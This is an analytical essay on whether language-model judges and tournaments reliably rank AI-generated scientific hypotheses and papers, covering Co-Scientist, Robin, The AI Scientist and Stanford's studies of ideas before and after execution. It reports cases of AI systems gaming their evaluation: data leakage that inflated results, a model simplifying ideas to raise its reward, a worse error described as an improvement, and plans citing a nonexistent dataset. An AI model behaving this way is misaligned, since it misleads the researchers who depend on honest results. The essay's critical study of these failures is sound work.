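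Penadés said in Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that the team deliberately picked a question it had already explored in its own experiments. This avoids the long wait for a laboratory to check a new hypothesis. Co-Scientist returned five ranked explanations within two days, according to *Conjecture machines*, Google DeepMind's essay on AI agents in science. The team's paper, *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, reports that the top-ranked explanation matched the unpublished finding and that some of the five opened new lines of research in the team's laboratories.

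Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer. But much of the answer was already in print. According to Kowatek's repost, Penadés's team had published a paper in 2023 about how this family of DNA elements "steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature", and Co-Scientist received that paper as input. Gottweis and colleagues' statement that the system had "only minimal background information" is generous, because that information included the most important clue.

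The 2023 paper contained only part of the answer. At that time, the researchers believed the elements could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that the elements also pick up loose tails outside it. The article suggests that Co-Scientist may have succeeded because it overlooked the supposed limitation that had held the humans back. Outsiders to a field sometimes succeed in the same way, but a system that overlooks supposed limitations will presumably also overlook real ones.

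Penadés accepts that "everything was already published, but in different bits", and says Co-Scientist put the bits together. He also said that other AI systems failed to find the answer, some even when the team gave them the paper describing it. His reply is a good defence of Co-Scientist as a tool, because combining scattered findings is a large part of scientific work and a system that does it in two days is worth having. Penadés has received no funding from Google, whereas Peltz received a small amount to cover the cost of his tests.

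This is the laboratory result most relevant to the ratings, because it concerns the order of the hypotheses. The hypothesis that matched the experiments came first of the five, which would happen one time in five if the order were random. The result is more impressive if the tournament had many other entries. But it is a single case, and the 2023 paper could have influenced the ranking as well as the hypothesis. A judge that had just read about stolen phage tails would probably find a hypothesis about them plausible, whether or not it was good at judging hypotheses in general.

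### Robin, which takes in laboratory data

*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) appeared in *Nature* on the same day as the Co-Scientist paper. Robin, a system from the research organization FutureHouse, also ranks its ideas with a language-model judge. The paper describes a workflow that runs from the first hypothesis through experimental strategy and data analysis to follow-up ideas.

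Robin starts from the name of a disease. According to the newsletter post *Musing 120*, it writes general questions about the disease for Crow, an agent that searches the literature. Robin then derives ten possible causes from Crow's answers. Crow prepares a report on each cause, describing a way to model it in cells and a laboratory test for drugs. The judge compares these reports in pairs, and Robin ranks them by the results. Another agent, Finch, analyzes the data from the experiments.

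Robin's makers applied the system to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of vision loss. Robin proposed helping a layer of cells behind the retina clear away debris. Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* lists two drugs found through this approach: ripasudil, which doctors already use for other purposes and which worked in cell experiments, and a second hit, KL001. Robin also suggested a follow-up experiment on gene activity, which pointed to the gene ABCA1 as a possible target. Nature Asia notes that the treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

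Results from real experiments influence what Robin proposes next, so it is not a nearly closed loop like Co-Scientist. If Robin's judge ranks a poor idea highly, a failed experiment can reveal the mistake before Robin builds on it. But this works only for ideas that reach the laboratory, and the judge helps decide which ones do. Clinical Laboratory International (2026), a trade publication, reports that human analysts confirmed Finch's conclusions, but Finch interprets data and does not rank hypotheses.

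### No low-rated or early hypotheses for comparison

The laboratory results support some of the top-ranked hypotheses. A system that produced only plausible-sounding nonsense would not have found two working targets for liver fibrosis or matched an unpublished mechanism. But ratings are informative only if highly rated hypotheses do better than lower-rated ones, and no laboratory tested a low-rated hypothesis.

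Suppose half of all the plausible drugs in Co-Scientist's leukemia tournament would have inhibited AML cells, regardless of rank. Testing any eight would then produce about four successes, and the ratings would be worthless as a guide. If only 5% of the drugs would have worked, four successes would be remarkable. Gottweis and colleagues' data fit both cases. Testing a few drugs from the bottom half of the ranking would have helped show which was true, at little extra cost, since the cell lines and equipment were already in place.

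In the first leukemia round, experts picked five drugs out of 30, and three worked. Experts who know the biology should choose better than random, so the success rate reflects their skill as well as Co-Scientist's. Nobody knows how many of the other 25 would have worked, but if six of the 30 were active, a random choice of five would include one active drug on average, and three or more only about 4% of the time.

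The largest gap is that none of these tests compared early output with late output, although Google claims that hypotheses improve as a run continues and uses more computation. According to Kowatek's repost, Co-Scientist produces its first ideas within about 15 minutes, then debates and revises them for hours or days. If the phage-tail hypothesis was among those first ideas, the remaining two days served only to rank it, and the case is no evidence that the rewriting that makes the curves rise also improves hypotheses. A blinded comparison of early and late hypotheses from the same runs would test this directly.

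The 11-goal expert study comes closest to such a test. Two of the three systems compared with Co-Scientist were models from its own Gemini 2.0 family, which answered without the tournament and with far less computation. If the extra computation had improved the hypotheses as much as the internal ratings suggest, the experts should have preferred Co-Scientist by a wide margin, but they preferred it in 18 of 33 comparisons.

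## The AI Scientist: more computation scored by an automated reviewer

Like Co-Scientist's developers, the developers of The AI Scientist report that quality rises with test-time compute. Sakana AI built the system with university researchers in Canada and Britain to write complete machine-learning papers. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026), published in *Nature* in March, reports that these papers improve when the system runs more experiments. The scores again come from a language-model judge, but the researchers tested this one against the decisions of human reviewers.

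Their institutions have promoted the finding. UBC Computer Science's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026) says the papers can be improved by "simply giving it more compute resources". Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* combines this with a second trend, that newer language models write higher-scoring papers, and suggests "a scaling law for scientific quality". The same automated reviewer scored the papers in both trends.

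### From idea to paper

A user gives The AI Scientist a subfield of machine learning. The system proposes ideas and discards those too close to published work. It then writes code, runs experiments and describes the results in a conference-style paper. One version starts from human-written code. The result about computation concerns the other, "template-free" version, which writes its own code.

The template-free version organizes its experiments as a tree. Each node contains one experiment's code, results and plots, and each experiment can run for up to an hour. If the code crashes, or a model that checks the plots flags them as misleading, the system marks the node as buggy and may try to repair it in a new node. Otherwise it may try to improve on the experiment. The search has four stages: a working prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which change or remove parts of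 a method to find out which ones matter. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the best node as the starting point for the next. A larger node budget therefore gives the system more attempts to fix and improve its experiments before it writes the paper.

Because these experiments run on a computer, The AI Scientist gets real results during a run, including whether a method improves accuracy. Co-Scientist, however, has no results during a run to show whether a drug kills leukemia cells.

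### How the Automated Reviewer works

The Automated Reviewer is o4-mini, an OpenAI model, with instructions based on the reviewer guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It writes five independent reviews of a paper, then combines them into one in the role of an area chair, the person who weighs the reviews at a conference. The output includes scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, an overall score from 1 to 10, and a decision to accept or reject. An overall score of 4 means "borderline reject" and 5 means "borderline accept".

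Lu and colleagues tested these decisions on papers submitted to ICLR, another leading conference, which publishes its rejections as well as its acceptances. One set contained 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024. During training, o4-mini might have seen some of these papers and whether they were accepted. A second set came from 2025, after the model's training data ended. The human benchmark is how well one committee's decisions predicted another's in an experiment at NeurIPS 2021, where the organizers sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees.

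| | Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Rejected papers it would accept | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Accepted papers it would reject | 52% | 17% | 17% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on accepted papers and on rejected papers, so guessing gives 50%. By this measure, the Automated Reviewer does about as well as a human committee, including on papers it cannot have seen.

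However, the human committees erred by being strict, each rejecting about half of the papers that the other accepted, whereas the Automated Reviewer errs by being lenient and would accept about half of the papers that ICLR rejected. ICLR had accepted 44% of the papers in the 2025 set. The error rates in the table imply that the Automated Reviewer would accept 66% of them, and that only about 56% of the papers it accepted would be ones that ICLR had accepted too. Its approval is therefore weak evidence that a paper is good enough for ICLR.

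Lu and colleagues also report that the Automated Reviewer has a higher F1 score than humans, with 0.67 on the 2025 set against 0.49 for humans. F1 combines the share of accepted papers that a reviewer finds with the share of its acceptances that are correct. This advantage means little, because leniency raises F1 when many of the papers are acceptable. A reviewer that accepted every paper in the 2025 set would get 0.61.

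The comparison with humans is also inexact because the two conferences had different submissions, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe another problem in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, a preprint of the same study with its supplement. The accepted ICLR papers were final versions, which their writers could revise after reading the reviews, but the rejected ones were original submissions. The Automated Reviewer may therefore be partly detecting revisions. The team chose the settings that did best in a smaller test, where their balanced accuracy was 77%. It fell to 69% and 66% in the main tests. Such a drop is common when researchers pick the best of several noisy results.

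Still, even a weak judge can detect a real difference between two groups of papers. An AUC of 0.65 is poor for judging a single paper, but averaging over dozens of papers largely cancels out random errors, though it doesn't remove a consistent bias.

### The gain from more experiments

Lu and colleagues measured the effect of computation by varying the number of nodes in the search and having the Automated Reviewer score the resulting papers. Their chart covers budgets from about 5 to 30 nodes and has four points, each labeled n = 30. If n is the number of papers, the chart is based on 120 papers in total.

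The main text describes the correlation between computation and quality as "strong" but doesn't give the size of the gain. The vertical axis runs from 3.2 to 4.0, so the gain is at most about 0.8 points on the ten-point scale. If we assume, for illustration, that the scores of individual papers have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two averages of 30 papers each has a standard error of about 0.26. Comparing only the two end points, a gain of 0.8 would then be clearly distinguishable from chance, but a gain of 0.4 would not.

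All of these scores are low. The top of the axis is only a borderline reject at a leading conference, although Yamada and colleagues consider a 4 roughly borderline for a workshop, a smaller meeting with lower standards for acceptance. So the claim that more computation produces better papers means here that the papers score higher but stay within the range a leading conference would reject.

An important advantage of this design over that of the Co-Scientist curves is that its horizontal axis shows an actual quantity of computation, the number of experiments, instead of time buckets. However, both datasets that Lu and colleagues name for these experiments, Waterbirds and CelebA, consist of images, so the curve may not hold for machine learning in general, let alone for science.

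More experiments should make a paper better, because bugs get fixed, comparisons become fairer, and ablations can show why a method works. But a longer search has more chances to find a result that looks good for a bad reason. Yamada and colleagues describe language-modeling experiments in which the system "cheated" by leaking information about upcoming text to the model that was supposed to predict it. The leak makes the results look impressive, so a search that favors good results will tend to keep them. The Automated Reviewer reads only the finished paper, not the code or the experiment logs, so it would often miss such a leak.

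### Three papers under human review

The team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025 called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which collects negative results and unexpected failures in deep learning. The workshop reviewed 43 papers, and its reviewers knew that some were AI-generated but not which ones.

One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it above the average acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. The other two scored below the threshold. The team withdrew the successful paper, as it had agreed with the organizers beforehand. The organizers said they would very probably have accepted it, but Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* reports that they never carried out the final step of review, at which they could in theory have rejected it.

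This is a real achievement for a machine-written paper, but the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If each of three papers has a 70% chance of acceptance, at most one will get in about 22% of the time, so the result is compatible with The AI Scientist's selected papers being no better than the average submission.

People chose the ideas, the experimental runs and the final drafts, although they didn't edit the papers. The successful paper came from one of 25 ideas in its pool, and the team picked its final text from 24 write-ups. Lu and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the same paper without this filtering, along with many others at greater cost, but someone would still have had to find it among them.

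The successful paper tested a penalty that was meant to help a neural network understand new combinations of familiar parts, and found that it didn't help. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) reprints two of the reviews and summarizes the third. The reviewers liked the topic and the clear analysis of a negative result, but wanted a better explanation of why the penalty should work, and tests on other tasks and kinds of network. One of the two reviewers who gave a 6 selected a confidence level meaning it was "quite likely" that the reviewer did not understand central parts of the paper.

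No outside reviewer compared papers produced with small and large computation budgets. The workshop result therefore shows what the system can produce when humans select from its output, but not whether the papers got better as the Automated Reviewer's scores rose.

### Compared with Co-Scientist's tournament

The Automated Reviewer scores each paper separately, so the average score could rise if every paper improved, unlike the average of Co-Scientist's relative ratings. Scores from separate runs are also comparable if the reviewer's model and instructions stay the same.

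That condition matters because the instructions strongly affect how strict the reviewer is. In Yamada and colleagues' tests, the standard prompt led it to accept 45% of the papers that ICLR had rejected. Adding a "positive" instruction raised this to 88%, and a "negative" one lowered it to 18%. The negative instruction hardly changed balanced accuracy, since the reviewer also rejected more good papers. The meaning of a score of 4 therefore depends on the prompt, but this doesn't affect a comparison between budgets under one prompt.

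The Automated Reviewer has also been tested against outside decisions. Its AUC of 0.65 is modest, but it lets readers judge how much weight the scores deserve. Nobody has published a comparable test of Co-Scientist's judge on hypotheses from its own tournaments.

The last difference is that Co-Scientist uses its match results to choose which hypotheses to develop further, while the Automated Reviewer scores a paper only after The AI Scientist has finished it, and the system can't revise the paper in response. The scores therefore don't affect the run, which removes the most direct way for a system to learn to produce what its judge scores highly.

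Other model judges do steer the search. GPT-4o chooses which experiments to extend, based partly on the quality of their plots, and OpenAI's o3 criticizes the code. The Automated Reviewer is also an OpenAI model, so it may share some of their preferences, and a longer search gives those preferences more influence. But the judges don't all apply the same standards. The prompt that asks for the biggest problem in an experiment tells the model to "never criticize the lack of statistical rigor", because a later step will deal with it. The developers also used the Automated Reviewer to compare configurations of The AI Scientist. If they kept the configurations that scored well, the reviewer's preferences could have shaped the system between runs, even though they didn't directly influence the search within a run.

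### From human papers to machine-written ones

The Automated Reviewer's accuracy figures come from conference submissions, nearly all presumably written by people, so they may not apply to The AI Scientist's papers. In human papers, polish is a clue to quality, because researchers who take care over their figures and prose have often taken care over their experiments too. A language model can produce fluent text and tidy tables whether or not the experiment was sound, so a reviewer that relies on polish could do well on human papers and badly on The AI Scientist's.

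The Automated Reviewer could also be poor at judging whether one unacceptable paper is better than another, even if it is good at separating acceptable papers from unacceptable ones. The tests measure how well it separates papers that ICLR accepted from papers that ICLR rejected. The scores on the computation curve lie between 3.2 and 4.0, so the curve depends on comparisons between unacceptable papers.

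Three workshop submissions provide a little direct evidence on machine-written papers. With its standard prompt, the Automated Reviewer placed all three below the bar for a conference. After the team adapted the prompt to workshops, the Automated Reviewer placed one above the bar, the same paper that the human reviewers preferred. Picking one of the three at random would match the human reviewers' preference a third of the time.

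Yamada and colleagues also compared papers that the template-based version wrote with four different language models. They read the papers by hand and judged Claude Sonnet 3.5's the best and GPT-4o's second best, and they write that the Automated Reviewer's scores validate this. Their tables support the ranking for Claude, which comes first in all three research areas, but DeepSeek Coder has a higher average than GPT-4o in two of them (2.63 to 2.60 and 2.81 to 2.67). The Automated Reviewer apparently detects large differences between machine-written papers but is less dependable on small ones. The gain from extra computation is 0.8 points or less, which may well be a small difference.

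The team closely examined one of the system's papers, on a method for generating simple two-dimensional data. The system reported a rise in error from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement". A layer meant to enlarge the input for one branch of the network effectively left its size unchanged. The Automated Reviewer raised valid concerns, such as the simplicity of the datasets, but according to Yamada and colleagues it only partly identified the real shortcomings, which take some knowledge of the field to recognize.

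### Acceptance is not truth

Even an automated reviewer that predicted conference decisions perfectly would show only which papers human reviewers would accept. Human reviewers consider whether a paper is interesting, new and clearly written as well as whether it is correct, and they rarely rerun the experiments.

When the team inspected the code for the successful workshop paper, they found that about 57% of the test data also appeared in the training data. This undermines a paper about how well networks handle new combinations, because a network can do well on repeated examples by memorizing them. The published reviews don't mention the overlap, and a reader of the paper could hardly have discovered it.

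The paper's description of its method was also unclear. The penalty applied to the network's input embeddings, the numbers that represent each input symbol. The team warned that readers might think it applied to the hidden state, the network's memory of what it has read so far. The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 made this mistake when summarizing the method, and reported being confident in the assessment.

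## Highly ranked ideas before and after they were carried out

The reviewers of The AI Scientist's workshop papers could see experimental results, but Co-Scientist's judge sees only proposals, as did the experts who ranked its answers. A group at Stanford tested how well judgments of proposals predict judgments of the completed work. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared ratings of written proposals from a language-model agent and from experts. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry out 43 of those ideas, then collected new ratings based on the results.

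### From 4,000 ideas to a shortlist

All the ideas were about new ways of prompting language models, a topic within natural language processing (NLP). They covered seven subtopics, such as reducing social bias and improving factual accuracy. For each subtopic, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet retrieved related papers and wrote 4,000 seed ideas.

After the agent removed near-duplicates, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas remained. The share of new ideas fell from batch to batch, even though the prompt included the titles of earlier ideas and an instruction not to repeat them.

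The agent ranked the remaining ideas in a Swiss-system tournament, which pairs entrants with similar running scores. Claude judged the matches and each win earned a point, so every idea had between 0 and 5 points after five rounds. These points are cruder than an internal Elo rating, but both come from a model judging its own proposals. The agent did not use the results to write new ideas, so this was best-of-N selection rather than a closed loop.

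As in Co-Scientist's tournaments, some ideas will rank highly by chance alone. If 200 ideas each have five matches and a coin toss decides every match, about six ideas will win all five.

### How well the ranker agreed with people

Si and colleagues checked that their judge did better than chance. They took 1,200 papers on language models submitted to the ICLR conference in 2024, rewrote them as proposals, and had models pick which of two proposals came from an accepted paper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 71.4% of the time, ahead of Claude 3 Opus (63.5%) and GPT-4o (61.1%).

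Si and colleagues also ran the tournament on all 1,200 papers. After one round, the ten top-ranked papers had an average review score 0.56 points above that of the bottom ten. The gap was 1.73 points after five rounds and 1.30 after six. More matches seem to have improved the ranking, but averages of ten papers are noisy. They chose five rounds because that gave the largest gap, so 1.73 probably overstates the ranking's accuracy a little.

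The ranker did much worse on new ideas. Si and colleagues tested whether models could tell the quarter of ideas that human reviewers had scored highest from the quarter they had scored lowest. Claude's pairwise ranker was 53.3% accurate and an earlier version of The AI Scientist's reviewer was 43.3% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The published percentages are all consistent with a sample of 60 ideas, which would give each a standard error of about 6.5 points, so none of the models was clearly better or worse than chance.

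People found the task hard too. When Si and colleagues split the human reviewers in half, one half's scores matched the other half's sorting only 56.1% of the time, compared with 71.9% for ICLR papers. Claude was therefore not far behind people on either task. Conference papers may be easier to sort because their experiments are finished, and a judge validated on them can still be nearly useless on proposals.

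### What reviewers thought of the proposals

For the main comparison, 49 NLP researchers wrote one idea each. A language model put all the human and AI ideas into the same style, and 79 researchers then reviewed them without knowing who or what had written them. In a small check, experts did no better than guessing at telling the AI ideas from the human ones. The AI ideas were still longer, averaging 1,186 words against 902 for the human ones.

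Si and colleagues included two sets of 49 model-generated ideas. Claude's ranking determined one set, and the paper's first author picked the other by hand from the same pool.

| Average score (1 to 10) | Experts' ideas | Model's ideas, ranked by Claude | Model's ideas, re-ranked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
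| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The lead in novelty, which was the result that drew attention, is statistically significant for both sets, whether one counts each review, each idea or each reviewer as a data point. But the experts' ideas were not their best work. Most experts came up with their idea on the spot, and on average the experts placed their idea in the top 43% of those they had worked on.

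For the question of ratings, the last two columns are more interesting. The person and the ranker agreed on only 17 of the 49 ideas, and the person's picks had higher averages on every measure. If the 17 shared ideas had the same scores in both sets, the 32 that the person chose instead beat the 32 they replaced by about 0.75 points overall. The pool evidently contained better ideas, by the reviewers' standards, than the ones the tournament put on top. (This was one person, who had also designed the study and knew what the review form asked.)

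### 43 ideas carried out

In the second study, Si and colleagues recruited researchers to carry out the proposals. Each participant chose topics and received a random idea on one of them, without learning whether it came from a model or an expert. Participants had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and could change experimental details but not the proposed method. Of the 43 people who finished, 24 had a model's idea and 19 had an expert's. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the papers and code blind.

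Carrying out ideas to evaluate them is expensive. Participants spent 103 hours on average and earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and reviewers earned $50 per review. That comes to about $2,900 per project, or $123,000 for all 43, excluding computing costs.

The table compares each group's scores before and after execution. The p-values are for the difference between the two groups' changes, and Si and colleagues adjusted them for testing several measures.

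| | Model's ideas: before → after | Change | Experts' ideas: before → after | Change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 | 0.025 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 | 0.003 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 | 0.004 |

Before execution, the model's ideas scored significantly higher than the experts' on all four measures. Afterward they scored lower on all four, but none of these final differences is significant when each idea counts once. Some are significant when each review counts separately, though four reviews of the same project are not four independent pieces of evidence. The results are therefore good evidence that the model's scores fell more than the experts' did, but not that the experts' ideas were better.

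### Why the model's ideas lost more

One explanation is that the model's ideas were weaker than they looked. Reviewers of a proposal often assumed the method would work and scored it on that basis. After execution, reviewers could see whether it had. One reviewer wrote that a model's idea "does not show marked improvements over a basic empathy prompting approach". Some plans also included steps that sounded good but could not be done, including an experiment on a dataset that does not exist.

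The fall in the model's novelty scores fits this explanation well. Running an experiment doesn't make an idea less original, and the experts' ideas kept their novelty scores. Part of the model's initial lead presumably came from how new its proposals sounded.

The two groups of reviewers also applied different standards. Before execution, the overall score closely followed excitement and novelty and had almost no correlation with feasibility (0.10). After execution, reviewers paid much more attention to experimental design, missing baselines and results. This change probably explains why even the experts' ideas lost 0.63 points overall. But it applied to both groups of ideas, so it can explain the additional fall in the scores of the model's ideas only if those ideas were particularly weak on the points that the earlier reviewers had ignored, which is close to the first explanation.

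Changes made during execution seem to matter less. Participants made about three changes per idea (2.9 for experts' ideas and 3.1 for the model's), mostly to datasets, models and prompts. In six ideas, all from the model, they replaced large evaluations by human annotators, such as native speakers of several languages, with automatic scoring to save time and money. The planned human study had been a main reason for one of these ideas' high excitement score, and its absence was later criticized. Si and colleagues repeated the analysis without the six ideas and found slightly larger falls in scores.

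Chance may also have contributed. In the first study, counting each idea once, the model's ideas led on expected effectiveness by 0.38 points when Claude ranked them and 0.47 when the person did. Among the 43 ideas that participants completed, the lead was 1.17, because the completed model ideas had unusually high scores and the completed expert ideas had somewhat low ones. Scores that are high partly by luck tend to fall when new reviewers score the same ideas, and this could account for up to 0.8 of the 1.83-point difference in effectiveness. It can't account for much of the difference in novelty, because the model's lead in novelty was about the same among the completed ideas as in the full sets.

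### What this means for an internal rating

Lower scores after execution are a problem for an internal rating only if they change the order of the model's ideas. If execution lowered every idea's score by two points, the best idea on paper would still be the best in practice.

Among the 24 AI-generated ideas, the correlation between overall scores before and after execution was −0.09. It was 0.17 for effectiveness, −0.02 for novelty and −0.32 for excitement. For the experts' ideas, the overall correlation was also weak, at 0.16. So reviewers' scores for the proposals were almost no help in predicting the scores for the finished projects.

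These correlations are imprecise. With 24 ideas, a correlation of −0.09 is compatible with a true value from about −0.48 to 0.32. Each score also came from only a few reviewers, which adds noise that pulls correlations toward zero. Finally, Claude or a person had already shortlisted all the model's ideas, and ranking a shortlist is harder than separating good ideas from terrible ones. A ranker could be useful for discarding the bottom half of a pool and still fail to identify the best idea.

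Other evidence also suggests that experts are poor at predicting which ideas will work better. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed NLP researchers pairs of published ideas and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. The majority vote of five specialists was right for 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9%. The sample is small and the specialists spent only about nine minutes on each pair, but most of them had published on the topic.

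Even if Co-Scientist's internal ratings agreed perfectly with the preferences of the experts in its 11-goal study, the ratings would still reflect any mistakes those experts make about untested proposals. Agreement with experts is good evidence that a judge has learned what experts like, but it can't replace comparing the ratings with results.

The average fall in scores after execution also matters when a tournament compares ideas from different sources. Before execution, the 24 model ideas scored between 0.8 and 1.2 points higher than the experts' ideas, but that lead was gone afterward. Co-Scientist's lead over its experts' best guesses also comes from ratings of written ideas. The same concern applies when late hypotheses are compared with early ones, if the late ones have had more rounds of rewriting to make them persuasive.

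It is unclear how far this result applies to Co-Scientist. Prompting research is a small field where experiments are cheap and success usually means a higher benchmark score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from mid-2024, and later models may be better at proposing ideas that work. Si and colleagues also fixed the process at 4,000 ideas and five rounds, so they did not test whether more computation would have produced ideas that held up better when carried out. The final measure was still a reviewer's score, although the reviewer now had data to look at.

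*The Ideation Bottleneck*, a 2026 paper on economics research, finds that AI-generated work trails human work by 2.23 standard deviations in the quality of its ideas and by 0.90 in their execution. This supports the view that ideas are the weaker part of AI-generated work, but it doesn't show whether a proposal's score predicts how the project turns out.

### Scoring ideas with execution in view

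Several groups have since tried to build judges that take execution into account. The simplest method is to include it in the scoring instructions. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (Zhang, 2026) used a rubric that rewards proposals for naming a dataset, a baseline, a metric and an implementation plan. No raw idea reached the threshold for a strong proposal, so selecting the best ones didn't help. After a language model refined some of the ideas, each run produced more than 20 strong proposals.

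Nobody carried out any of these ideas, and Zhang says the scores are only a proxy. The same small, 3-billion-parameter model wrote and judged the ideas. A refinement step that fills in missing details will naturally score well on a rubric that counts details, but a detailed plan can still be flawed. The Stanford participants had already encountered one that included an imaginary dataset.

Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, tested the effect of rewriting more directly. They used 26 pairs, each containing an idea that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite of it. A judge that read only the final text preferred the rewrite in ten of the pairs, and giving it access to retrieved literature did not prevent this. Ten is fewer than half, and some of the rewrites might have worked if tested. But if Co-Scientist's judge had the same preference, it would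 favor the Evolution agent's rewrites.

A second approach compares ideas with what the field went on to do. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) used a model to generate 200 ideas from literature up to June 2023, then looked for similar papers published in the following 30 months and scored each idea by the citations and venue of its best match. Ideas from a version that could search the literature scored 2.5 times as high as ideas from one that couldn't. A language-model judge rated the two sets about the same (7.44 and 7.40 out of 10). Among the ideas from the searching version, those the judge rated more novel tended to match papers with less impact (a correlation of −0.29).

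The method itself partly produces the negative correlation, because an original idea is less likely to resemble anything published soon afterward. The model's training data also ran to December 2023, so it could have memorized some of the "future" papers. Neither problem easily explains why the judge missed such a large difference between two systems that used the same underlying model.

The most promising judges are trained on the outcomes of past ideas. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas with known outcomes and gave it a tool for finding relevant papers. Its accuracy on newer pairs rose from about 52% to 77%. On the 45 pairs that the specialists had judged, its accuracy was 64.4%. They also asked it whether each of 33 ideas from the Stanford project would beat its baseline, and it was right about 21 of them. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of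 the time, and always predicting that the baseline would win might also do well if most of the new ideas failed.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar result with a much smaller model. Using 11,488 pairs of ideas from public benchmark leaderboards, it found that a model with 8 billion parameters reached 77.1% accuracy after training on the outcomes, while GPT-5 reached 61.1% without such training. These pairs are easier than the ones a tournament has to decide, because the dataset leaves out near-ties and every idea in it was good enough for someone to publish its results. Still, both studies suggest that models can learn to predict outcomes by training on past outcomes, and that they mostly lack this skill otherwise. Co-Scientist's judge is Gemini with a prompt, without this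 training.

### Letting experiments decide

In some fields a system can run every idea instead of predicting which ones will work. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes changes to a training program, writes the code, and receives the measured result. It then uses the ideas that beat the baseline to write new ones, over ten rounds of 50 or 80 ideas each. This loop resembles Co-Scientist's, with experiments in place of the judge.

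The search improved results on both tasks. On the first, training a small model to solve math problems, accuracy rose from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best student in a Stanford course (68.8%). On the second, training a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible, the time fell from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, although the human record is 2.1. The search also found better ideas than best-of-N selection did with the same number of attempts. Some of the gain in accuracy may be luck, since 69.4% is the highest of about 500 results on the same test problems. Si and colleagues also did not check whether the winning ideas work on other data or larger models.

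When ideas were scored by experiment, the curves differed from Co-Scientist's. Of the three models, only Claude 4.5 Opus kept finding better ideas as the search went on. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 leveled off early, and Sonnet found its 69.4% solution in the second round after the initial batch.

Si and colleagues also trained a model on the experimental results, rewarding it for ideas that performed well. The average accuracy of its ideas on the math task rose from 25% to 34% over 40 rounds of training, but the best idea in each round did not improve. On the language-model task, 119 of the 128 ideas in the final round were versions of the same two simple changes, up from 51 at the start. Failed experiments scored zero, and more complicated ideas failed more often, so the model could raise its average by proposing simpler ones.

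## Whether more computation makes a model a better judge of its own work

Co-Scientist can't test its hypotheses in a laboratory during a run, but it can use more computation to judge them, through more matches and longer debates. The best argument that this works is a mathematical proof in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The proof shows that, with enough computation, a tournament judged by a language model can pick a correct answer with a probability as close to 100% as desired, if the model meets certain conditions.

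### What the theorem assumes and promises

The proof covers problems whose answers are either correct or incorrect. In the knockout version, a model writes N candidate answers, and a program pairs them at random. The model compares each pair K times. The candidate with more votes advances, and the last one left is the output.

The first condition is that each attempt has some chance, p_gen, of being correct. The second is that whenever the model compares a correct answer with an incorrect one, it picks the correct one with a probability of at least p_comp, which must be above 0.5. Then

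chance of failure ≤ (1 − p_gen)^N + ⌈log2 N⌉ × e^(−2K(p_comp − 0.5)²)

The first term is the chance that none of the N candidates is correct. The second is an upper bound on the chance that a correct candidate loses to an incorrect one in any of the log2 N rounds (rounded up). Adding candidates shrinks the first term but adds a few rounds, and adding comparisons shrinks the second term.

Suppose a model solves a problem on 20% of attempts and writes 16 candidates. The chance that all 16 are wrong is about 3%. If the model picks the correct answer in 60% of comparisons, keeping the formula's second term below 5% takes about 220 comparisons per pair. At 70%, it takes only 55. The formula overestimates the number needed, and about 120 comparisons would be enough in the first case. Chen and colleagues also proved that adding candidates is enough even if the number of comparisons per pair stays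 fixed, though the chance of failure then falls more slowly.

The second condition is demanding because it applies to every pair. One incorrect answer that the model tends to prefer over the correct ones is enough to void the guarantee. The league version is more forgiving. Each candidate meets K random opponents, and the one with the highest win rate is the output. Some correct answers must then have a higher average win rate than every incorrect answer, by a margin Δ, but the judge may get particular pairs wrong. If p_cs is the chance of writing one of these strong correct answers,

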